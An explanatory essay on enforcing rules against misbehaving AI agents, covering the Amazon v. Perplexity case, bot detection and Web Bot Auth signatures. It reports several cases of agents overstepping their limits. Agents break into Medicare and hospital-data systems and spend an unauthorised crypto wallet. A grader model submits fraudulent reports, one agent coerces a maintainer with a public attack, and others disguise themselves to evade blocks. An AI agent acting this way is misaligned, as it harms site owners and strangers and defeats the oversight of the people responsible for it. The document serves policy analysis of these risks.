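# Search engines and browsers as enforcers against misbehaving AI agents

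## What gatekeepers are and how AI agents reach the web

Search engines, browsers, app stores and payment networks do much of the everyday policing of the internet. If a web shop steals card numbers, a search engine can drop it from its results, a browser can show a warning page before opening it, and a card network can stop it from taking payments. Each company can withhold something the shop needs without having to catch the thief. A newer question is whether they could do the same to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or writing to other systems. Some agents have already accessed systems against the owners' wishes.

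Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can find and buy products on Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. As Chaffer recounts in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Amazon alleged that the agent got around the site's bot-blocking systems and passed for a human shopper by falsely identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that Comet was the shopper's authorised representative.

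If Amazon's account is right, Amazon tried to stop Perplexity's agent, and Perplexity could have made the agent identify itself or kept it out of the store. Other companies carried the agent's requests and moved the shopper's money. Any of them could in principle have refused, but it is much less clear whether they could have told that anything was wrong.

Cases like this one involve three roles. The user is the person or organisation whose instructions an agent follows, here the shopper. The operator is the company that runs the agent as a service for users, here Perplexity. The developer is the company that trained the agent's model, and it may also be the operator.

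### Gatekeepers and chokepoints

A gatekeeper is a private company that can prevent misconduct by refusing a service the wrongdoer needs. The idea comes from *Gatekeepers*, in which the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) described private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. For example, a firm with false books will struggle to sell shares if no accountant will sign the books. Refusal is most effective at a chokepoint, a service that many wrongdoers need and few companies supply. Card payments are a chokepoint because a handful of networks carry most of them. Web hosting is hardly one, since a customer removed by one host can rent from another.

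Kraakman asked when the law should penalise a gatekeeper for failing to refuse. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for this liability, which also serve as a rough test of whether a gatekeeper is useful at all.

The misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties against the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Amazon could find Perplexity and sue it, so the case for enlisting anyone else was fairly weak. The case is much stronger when the wrongdoer is an anonymous person running an agent at home on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Kraakman also required that private incentives to act be missing or inadequate. Amazon has every reason to guard its own store, but an internet provider loses nothing when a customer's agent misbehaves in someone else's store.

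Kraakman also required that the gatekeeper be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of the wrongdoer's preferences or the alternatives on the market. One browser's refusal does little if the user can install another. His last condition is that legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost, which depends on how much of it the gatekeeper can see. He added the costs to innocent third parties as a further consideration.

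Zittrain's history describes a gatekeeper that could not reliably prevent misconduct. The file-sharing company Grokster closed after the US Supreme Court ruled against it in 2005, but people could still find and trade music with the copies of its program on their computers, because the program no longer depended on the company. In much the same way, an agent that runs on a downloaded model can keep working without the company that released the model.

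Zittrain extended the idea to companies that carry, host or index other people's material online, and then to software makers who can remotely disable a program after installation. He thought regulators should leave that power alone. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) added that regulators now require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to pressure or punish violators. He warned that a badly designed version of this system would create broad, unaccountable authority.

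Kraakman also separated gatekeepers by how well they know the people they deal with, and his labels fit the companies around an agent quite well. A bouncer turns away anyone who fails a simple test. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can watch and steer their behavior. A whistleblower reports what it finds to the authorities.

### The path of one request

When a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets, the instruction goes to the operator, whose software passes it to the model and turns the model's output into clicks and page requests. If all of this runs on the operator's machines, the operator can see the instruction, the pages the agent reads and every action it takes. This puts the operator in the best position of anyone on the path to supervise the agent, and it can halt the task or close the user's account. If a separate developer supplies the model over the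 internet, the developer can see the text that goes in and out of the model and can cut the operator off. If the model is open-weight, the developer sees none of this text and has no service to withdraw.

The agent then needs a way to fetch web pages, often an ordinary browser. The browser handles each page after decryption, so its maker could build in a check or have the browser refuse to load a site. But the browser runs on someone else's computer, so the maker learns only what it designed the browser to send back. Some agents fetch the raw data without rendering the page, as the internet company Cloudflare explains in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), and a browser maker may then not be involved at all.

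From there the request crosses a network, which may belong to a home internet provider, a data centre or a VPN (a service that relays a customer's traffic through its own addresses). The company running the network can see which addresses are exchanging data, when, and how much, but encryption hides the page and whatever the agent types into it. The company can disconnect a customer, but it can hardly tell a ticket purchase from a fraud from this information.

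Many websites use a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare's that receives a website's traffic first and can filter it. Cloudflare sorts the evidence about a client, the program making a request, by where it comes from. A client has to reveal an IP address, the number that marks its connection to the internet, and it usually opens an encrypted session whose technical details help to tell one program from another. It also sends optional information, such as login credentials and the "User-Agent" header, a line of text that names the browser. The server adds its own observations, such as the time. None of this evidence is conclusive, and any program can, for example, write "Chrome" in its User-Agent header.

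The proxy can block the request, slow it down or set the client a puzzle. It can also ask for money. Cloudflare's pay per crawl scheme lets a site answer an AI crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk) with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. The proxy decides quickly, based on the visible features of the request. It cannot see the instruction that set the agent off or what happens to the page afterwards, so a request for the seating plan looks the same whether the user wants two seats or two hundred.

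The ticket site has more information because it can see the account, its history and the contents of the basket. It can cancel the order or close the account, but either sanction punishes the user, not the operator. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that the head of product at X, the social network, similarly threatened to ban any user who experimented with automated access through agents like OpenClaw, a program that can operate a person's own browser. They argue that existing law and terms of service leave platforms and security companies practically free to block agents as they please, and that users lose a great deal of useful help as a result. Those users are the innocent third parties in Kraakman's account.

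The last step is payment. The bank that issued the card and the card network can both see the merchant, the amount and the account, and either can decline the charge, but neither sees the pages that led up to it. Some newer payment systems would give the merchant a little more information. Search Engine Journal described a Cloudflare proposal that lets an agent carry a readable name showing which organisation is behind it. Agents don't have to declare a name, and each merchant decides whether to favour those that do.

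So the company that knows what the user asked for is at the opposite end of the path from the company that suffers the harm, and the companies in between each handle only part of the interaction.

A site can also ask agents to stay away, usually through robots.txt, a plain text file listing the pages it wants automated visitors to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues write that most scrapers, programs that copy data from websites, respected robots.txt and still do, while early AI agents such as PerplexityBot ignored it and disguised the traces that would have let sites block them. The file still gives visitors notice, which may later help the site show that a visitor was unwelcome.

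### Hosted and local agents

How much these companies can see depends heavily on where the agent runs. A hosted agent runs on its operator's computers and sends its requests from there. Some operators, including OpenAI and Google, attach a cryptographic signature that a site can check to confirm which company sent the agent. The site still may not know which person the agent is acting for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty, because agents act for millions of people but the server receives requests only from an intermediary.

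A local agent runs on the user's machine, often inside the user's browser. Pattison and colleagues describe several ways to set one up. The agent can control a browser in which the user has already logged in, it can work through a browser extension, or the user can give it cookies, the small files that keep a login active. The agent then appears to the site as an existing customer using their usual account, so it can open paywalled articles that the user's subscription covers.

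Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand, and holds that both need anonymity. That seems right for harmless agents, but it complicates enforcement because harmful local agents get the same anonymity. Cloudflare has since started to offer site owners more help with personal agents, and *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced tools for seeing them and managing their access.

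### How much traffic comes from agents

On 30 September 2026, Cloudflare reported in *The Internet has a second audience* that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. The figure covers only sites behind Cloudflare, and the share may be different elsewhere. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would not pass the halfway mark until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026), but they passed it in June.

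Press reports of the June figures gave 57.4% for bots and 42.6% for humans, and SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) wrongly attributed the entire bot share to agents. Automated traffic also includes search engines' crawlers and crawlers that gather text for training AI models. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare put training at 52% of the crawler requests it could sort by purpose in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* gives the bots' share as a share of webpage requests, so a crawler that fetches ten thousand pages counts ten thousand times as much as a person who reads one article.

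Fortune reported that the security company HUMAN Security measured 7,851% growth in a year in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms. Growth that large suggests a very small starting point, and the figure doesn't show what share of traffic these agents make up now. HUMAN also found that training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, which leaves at most about a third for scrapers and agents together. These counts probably classify some agents as human, since a local agent in a user's browser can look just like the user, and nobody has a good number for agents alone.

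### Destinations and visitors

Gatekeepers' existing sanctions work mostly on destinations. A fraudulent shop has to keep and publicise a web address to attract customers. A browser warning or a lost search ranking reduces its traffic, and if it moves to a new address, it starts again with no visitors.

An agent visiting someone else's online shop has no audience to lose, and nobody looks for it in a search engine. Browser warnings protect people about to open a page, but here the page needs protection from the visitor. The site or its reverse proxy can block the agent, but Cloudflare points out that a blocked client can return with a new account and no damage to its reputation.

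The web also has far better mechanisms for holding websites accountable than for policing the clients that visit them. Certificate authorities, which vouch for a website's identity so that a browser can connect to it securely, follow common rules and face consequences when they break them. Cloudflare notes that nothing equivalent exists for clients. It attributes this to a trilemma, in which a system of access can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The web started out decentralised and anonymous. Requiring a login adds accountability but gives up anonymity. No widely deployed system yet keeps visitors both anonymous and accountable, and doing so would probably require rules and someone to enforce them.

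An agent that visits websites can also become a destination when it runs a website, opens an online shop, or publishes an app or browser extension. Gatekeepers can then hurt it as they would any other site or seller, through a warning, a lower ranking, removal from an app store or the loss of a payment account. The agent's operator is usually a destination too. Perplexity needs people to find and download Comet, so a gatekeeper that couldn't detect Comet's visits to Amazon could still make Comet harder to get. That would also punish Comet users who had never sent it to Amazon.

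## Deciding what counts as misbehaviour and who answers for it

A gatekeeper that wants to act against a harmful agent has to decide what the offence was and who should be penalised for it. Both are fairly easy to decide for a fraudulent shop, because stealing card numbers is a crime and the shop's owner did it on purpose. But an agent has no money or reputation of its own to lose, and the person who started it may have asked for something innocent.

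### Six kinds of misconduct

The table sorts agents' misbehaviour into six classes. The last column gives the rough legal position in the United States, where the most important court case so far took place.

| Class | What it covers | Rough position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Getting into systems or data without permission | A crime if someone does it intentionally |
| Fraud and unwanted purchases | Spending money by deception or without the owner's approval | Fraud is a crime; an honest mistake is usually a dispute about a refund |
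| Ignoring a site's stated rules | Entering or acting where the site has said agents may not | Breach of contract if the user accepted the rules; otherwise usually just unwelcome |
| Overload | Sending more requests or material than a site can handle | A crime if someone means to knock the site out; otherwise a civil claim at most |
| Publishing harmful or false material | Posting attacks, falsehoods or unwanted text | Damaging falsehoods can be defamation, a civil wrong; poor or unwanted text is just unwelcome |
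| Concealing identity | Passing for a human or for another program | Usually legal in itself, though it may break a site's terms or form part of a fraud |

Most of these crimes depend on intent. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, as the appeals judge Milan Smith (2026) set out in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. An agent can break into a server without anyone having wanted it to, so there may be nobody to prosecute even though someone was harmed. A gatekeeper such as a bank or a browser maker can still refuse service over what the agent did, whatever its user intended. It makes sense for gatekeepers to define offences by conduct and damage, and to consider intent when deciding how severe the sanction should be.

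Gatekeepers should probably be slowest to punish agents for ignoring a site's rules, because sites write those rules for their own benefit. Amazon's terms prohibit robots and data-gathering tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), and its customers agree to those terms. In August 2025 Amazon also changed its robots.txt file to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, PPC Land reported, though robots.txt is only a request. At the time, Amazon was testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. A gatekeeper that punished every agent Amazon objected to would be serving Amazon's commercial interests.

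Concealment is awkward because people browse anonymously all the time, and Cloudflare thinks their personal agents should be able to as well. But an operator that disguises its agent after a site has refused it is doing something worse than one that never labelled the agent at all. Amazon and Perplexity dispute whether Perplexity did this, by knowingly changing the agent's User-Agent header once Amazon had managed to block it. (Cloudflare had already struck Perplexity from its list of verified bots over disguised crawling.)

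AI agents can overload people as well as servers. Somebody has to check what an agent writes on Wikipedia, and the volunteer editor Ilyas Lebleu says in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

### The incidents at OpenAI

The best-documented intrusion took place in Australia. Around 4 or 5 in the morning on 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails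 and text messages that the government released to parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for public tip-offs. OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server run instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it reached patient records. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email was sent.

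83 days passed between the breach and the first warning, at least 29 of them after OpenAI had written up the incident. Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the agent on its own, so the agency had no chance to block the agent or complain to anyone.

SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. He raised "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned the delay, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). A forensic investigation, a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies followed. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

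By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one of them, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. When the site refused the agent's request, the agent got round the access controls. Its written reasoning raised the question several times of whether this was ethical, but the agent carried on.

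Another model spent someone else's money during a test on 26 June. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment that its task required. In its reasoning, the model treated the funds as "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public. OpenAI discovered this in September. In a third case, a model that was looking up public data accessed and changed internal systems. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

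One company, OpenAI, found these cases in its own records and published them, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. They are better evidence of how hard misbehaviour is to detect, because OpenAI had logs of what its agents did, including their reasoning, and still took months to find many of the incidents.

OpenAI did not always disclose incidents promptly either. When a swarm of its agents targeted a small German wiki, the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the incident. A gatekeeper that relied on developers to report their own agents would have learned of this incident late.

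### Agents that answer back

Wikipedia's volunteers were much quicker. An account called TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Gizmodo dates its discovery to early March, so the account probably lasted only days, although Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* says it lasted weeks. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) identifies the agent's user as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, who had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting.

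According to ForkLog, a volunteer called SecretSpectre noticed the account after it had published several articles and asked about it, and the agent immediately admitted that it was an AI. Lebleu then blocked it under Wikipedia's rule against unregistered bots. The agent later published several blog posts complaining about the ban. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one in which the agent pointed out that its edits cited verifiable sources.

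That may well be true, but it doesn't matter much. The offence was running a bot without approval, which breaks the site's rules but isn't a crime. Later that month the editors voted 40 to 2 for a stricter guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for polishing an editor's own text.

TomWikiAssist was easy to deal with because it was candid. It even gave Jacobs's full name without anyone asking. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* points out that this created a problem under Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, services that relay traffic through ordinary home connections. It stopped and editors blocked it, but it never disclosed who was behind it.

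A month earlier, in February, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision (Anthropic, 2026). He was the person most likely to notice the attack, but it was already public by the time he could.

Both agents responded to a refusal by publishing complaints where the site that had refused them had no power. A block that protects one site can lead to a different kind of misconduct on another, and a gatekeeper that keeps separate records for each site would miss the connection.

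### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this after the launch. Because the refusal was clear, the dispute was over whether ignoring it broke the law. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar Californian statute. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

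In March 2026 a district judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed and granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the order barred Perplexity from using agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's site and directed the company to destroy the data it had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order just before it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August a three-judge panel overturned the injunction.

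Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. Comet's agent, the Assistant, is neither, "however advanced" it may be, because it is a tool. So the court had to decide whether Perplexity used this tool to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has explained access as entering the computer system itself.

The answer depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In the court's view, the user entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

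The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's suit was civil, but the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words must mean the same in both kinds of case. If Perplexity had violated it, Perplexity's users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with a browser. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading.

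Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method for a customer, which the judges thought rather abstract. It also cited security risks, but only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

This was a close call, because in 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. The company had kept causing messages to go out on Facebook, with its users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop, which sounds a lot like Comet. Smith distinguished the case partly because the earlier judges had assumed, without discussing it, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the result but noted that the court had not overturned the older decision.

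For other agents, the most important question is how far the ruling depends on Comet running locally. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, also traces the reasoning to the fact that the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The operator of a hosted agent could not make the same argument, but the court did not decide such a case. It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as the one accessing Amazon.

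If the distinction holds, two agents could do the same shopping for the same customer and only one operator would risk liability for hacking. That would give operators a reason to build local agents, which are also the hardest for sites to recognise. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what operators do to help their users. The law would then treat an operator that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" as the one acting.

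Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

The case continues because the appeals court ruled only on the temporary order. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and cited evidence from servers that it said contradicted Perplexity's account. The evidence could matter a good deal, because the ruling depended on which computers communicated with Amazon's.

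### What sites can still do

After the ruling, sites can still use contracts and technical blocks to control access. In a footnote, Smith wrote that the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. The court's refusal to order Perplexity to stay out did not require Amazon to let the Assistant in.

Amazon used both tools against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Constantin lists Amazon's complaints: Meta never said Muse would visit, the agent does not identify itself, and it appears to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see people's passwords.

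A site can block an agent immediately and without a judge, but only if it recognises the agent. A contract can still be enforced when an agent slips through, as long as someone finds out later. But it binds whoever agreed to it, usually the customer, so Amazon's easiest contract claims would be against people who were trying to buy things from Amazon. Goldman also worries that if sites can turn any term into a legal barrier, ordinary people may break the law by accident because they did not check every site's rules before visiting. Yet he finds it hard to say why the law should ignore a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

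### Who should bear the sanction

A sanction can fall on the agent's session, its user, its operator or the developer of its model.

The session is the agent's current connection or login. Ending it is the mildest sanction and the only one that doesn't require knowing who is behind the agent. An innocent visitor whose session is ended by mistake loses a few minutes. On Wikipedia, the block ended TomWikiAssist's edits, but the agent that the hospital data site refused got in anyway. Nobody learns anything from a refusal, either, unless it reaches a person who can change what the agent does next.

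Punishing the user makes sense when the user chose the misconduct or could easily have prevented it. Jacobs ran an agent on a site that requires approval for bots, and he could have asked for it. Temporarily suspending his own editing rights would have been harsh but not absurd. The case for punishing Amazon's customers is weaker. Closing the accounts of those who persist after seeing the warning message would probably stop them, but it would punish them for a dispute between two companies over how agents should identify themselves.

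The hardest case is an agent that acts against its user's wishes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) recounts how, in August 2026, an Australian man's assistant found a security flaw while booking gym classes for him and reserved places months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. It discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

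Banning the man from the gym would deter very little, because he never decided to remove anyone. The threat of a ban could work earlier, when people choose an agent and decide how closely to watch it, and this argument is stronger if he knew about the flaw when he made his second request. But it assumes that users can tell a careful agent from a reckless one, and most of them can't. The gym can still cancel the bookings and put the stranger back on the list, which removes the gain from the misconduct without blaming the user for it.

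The operator is usually a better target than the user, because one change to its software alters the behaviour of every copy. Perplexity could make Comet identify itself, which banning individual shoppers would not achieve. If a company had run the gym assistant as a service, it could have required the user's approval before any action that affected another customer.

But some agents have no operator. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer came from an agent that a user ran with OpenClaw, and there was no company between the user and the model to supervise them.

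The developer is the natural party to hold responsible when the fault lies in the model. Forlini reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects OpenAI's agents learned to cheat because automated graders had rewarded undetected cheating during training. Only a developer can fix a flaw in training. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring, and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. OpenAI was easy to hold responsible because it had trained the model, run the agent and set the task.

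Different parties can also hold those roles. OpenAI described a separate set of 19 events in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The agents had permission to attack only simulated networks, but the institute had given them live internet access and switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyberattacks to measure the model's full ability. A sanction against OpenAI for those two events would not have reached the institute, which set the test conditions.

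Sanctions against a developer are also imprecise. A site that refused every agent built on one company's model would turn away millions of harmless users to stop a few bad ones, assuming it could tell which model an agent used. Gadget Review mentions a failed attempt in the TomWikiAssist affair to trigger a "kill switch" in Claude, Anthropic's model. Open-weight models have no such switch. If the attempt had worked, it would have stopped one agent without affecting Claude's other users, so it was closer to ending a session than to punishing Anthropic.

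A sensible order would be to stop the session first, undo the damage where possible, and then pursue whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. That will often be the operator, but enforcers first need to know whose agent it was. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while working on a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed the attack and suspected an AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, but Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that the company at first took the intrusion for a deliberate attack, presumably by a Chinese lab.

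## Identifying agents and detecting harmful conduct

As Hugging Face's wrong guess suggests, an enforcer has to work out both whose agent is making a request and whether it is doing harm. These are separate problems, because a fully identified agent can still steal data, and an anonymous one is usually doing something harmless, such as shopping.

### The older signals

Websites have long sorted visitors by the name a program declares, its network address, its browser's fingerprint, the speed of its requests and its ability to solve a puzzle. These signals work fairly well against crude scripts, but all of them are less reliable against an agent that uses an ordinary browser.

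The name an agent declares is the weakest evidence of its identity. Cloudflare notes that agents often use Chrome's name in the User-Agent header because they have no clear way to identify themselves as partly automated browsers. If the agent is controlling a real copy of Chrome, the name is accurate, but a website can't tell from it whether a person or an agent is clicking.

Network addresses are harder to fake, and some operators publish a list of the addresses their agents use. But companies that rent space from the same host may share an address, and addresses change as companies move their equipment. Sites also have to guess how many people use each address. In an example from Cloudflare, a site that normally accepts 10 requests per second from a client might accept 100 from an address that seems to belong to a VPN. One abusive agent could then send as many requests as the site allows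 for ten people. An agent running on a user's own computer uses the same network address as the user, so the address doesn't help a site tell them apart.

A browser fingerprint combines small technical details, such as how a program sets up encryption, its screen size and its fonts, into a pattern that distinguishes one program or device from another. Sites can collect it without the visitor's cooperation. Fingerprints work well for catching a simple script that claims to be Chrome, because the script usually sets up encryption differently from the real browser. But an agent running inside real Chrome has Chrome's fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't reveal it. Thousands of people using hosted agents may also arrive through identical cloud browsers, so a site can no longer treat one fingerprint as one person. Sites can also use the same details to track people for advertising.

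Gradient, which invests in companies that build browser agents, points out that rate limits are based on the assumption that visitors click at human speed. A slow agent can stay under the limit, and an operator can spread a large job over many addresses. A fast agent may also be harmless, such as one comparing forty hotels for a family.

The puzzle is usually a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Models that understand images can solve many of these tests, and a local agent that gets stuck can ask its user for help.

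Agents also set off false alarms. A bank may lock an account if someone logs in from London and then from Oregon ten minutes later, because nobody can travel that fast. A Londoner whose hosted agent runs in a data centre in Oregon may do this every day.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth lets operators sign their agents' requests, so a site can check who sent them without relying on these clues. Suppose a company runs a shopping agent and owns the domain agent.example.

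The company first generates a linked pair of keys, one private and one public. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to forge them. The setup guide in Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* uses Ed25519, a common signature scheme.

The company then publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard address on its website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, defines the file's format and address, as well as a header called Signature-Agent, which gives sites the directory's location.

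When the agent requests a page from a shop, the company's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These typically include the shop's domain name, so a signature for one shop won't work at another. The software lists the parts in a header called Signature-Input, together with an identifier for the key, an expiry time and a tag marking the request as Web Bot Auth. It joins the parts into a single text, signs it with the private key and puts the signature in another header.

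The shop or its reverse proxy can now check the request. Cloudflare rejects the request if the expiry time has passed, because an attacker might be resending a genuine request they captured earlier. It then checks the tag, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and tests the signature with the public key. The test fails if someone changed a signed part along the way, but it doesn't detect changes to parts the company did not sign.

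A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed those parts of the request. Unless the key has leaked, the signer is the operator. This is stronger evidence of identity than a name in a header, which anyone can copy.

A signature does not prove that an agent will behave well. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal could have signed every request and still broken in. A signature would have helped afterwards, because Services Australia could have identified OpenAI from its own logs if it had a reason to check them.

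The signature also does not identify the user or establish the agent's purpose. PPC Land described a Cloudflare proposal for a digital contact card that would list the operator's name, contact details, purpose and expected rate of requests. The card would make it much easier to complain to the operator. But operators would write their own cards, so a fraudulent operator could state a false purpose.

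A fraudster can also buy a domain, generate keys and sign every request correctly in an afternoon. A signature from an unknown operator shows only that its requests come from the same source as other requests signed with that key. The signature is useful only if someone keeps a record of the operator's past conduct.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, adds that engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. An agent may also create a subagent to do part of its task, and it is not obvious which of the two a site needs to know about. She distinguishes identity from permission, since a site can know exactly which software is calling without knowing whether to let it in.

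Some products treat verified identity as nearly the same as good conduct. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, announced that its firewall automatically allows AI agents verified through Web Bot Auth. This gives operators a good reason to sign their agents' requests, and it is a reasonable starting point if the site can stop trusting an operator whose agents cause trouble.

### The state of the standard

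The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on bot authentication on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026 and a guide to good practice by August.

The standard for signing automated requests is well behind companies' use of signatures. OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare and AWS already sign requests from their platforms, but the IETF draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) became a working-group document only on 1 September 2026. It may still change, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless someone updates it. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are writing the draft, and their companies are among those with the most to gain from a standard.

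An early *DRAFT Charter* said the group's design should not introduce any new "choke points" around the identity of programs other than browsers. Under the vaguer version on the IETF's site, the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The concern is sensible, because whoever keeps a list of trusted operators becomes a gatekeeper if most sites rely on it.

### Cloudflare's list of verified bots

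Cloudflare already keeps a list of bots that meet two conditions, described in *Verified bots*. First, a bot must identify itself reliably, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent header, or a lookup that connects its IP address to its owner's domain. Second, it must obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable, and have no record of attacking sites or evading site owners' wishes.

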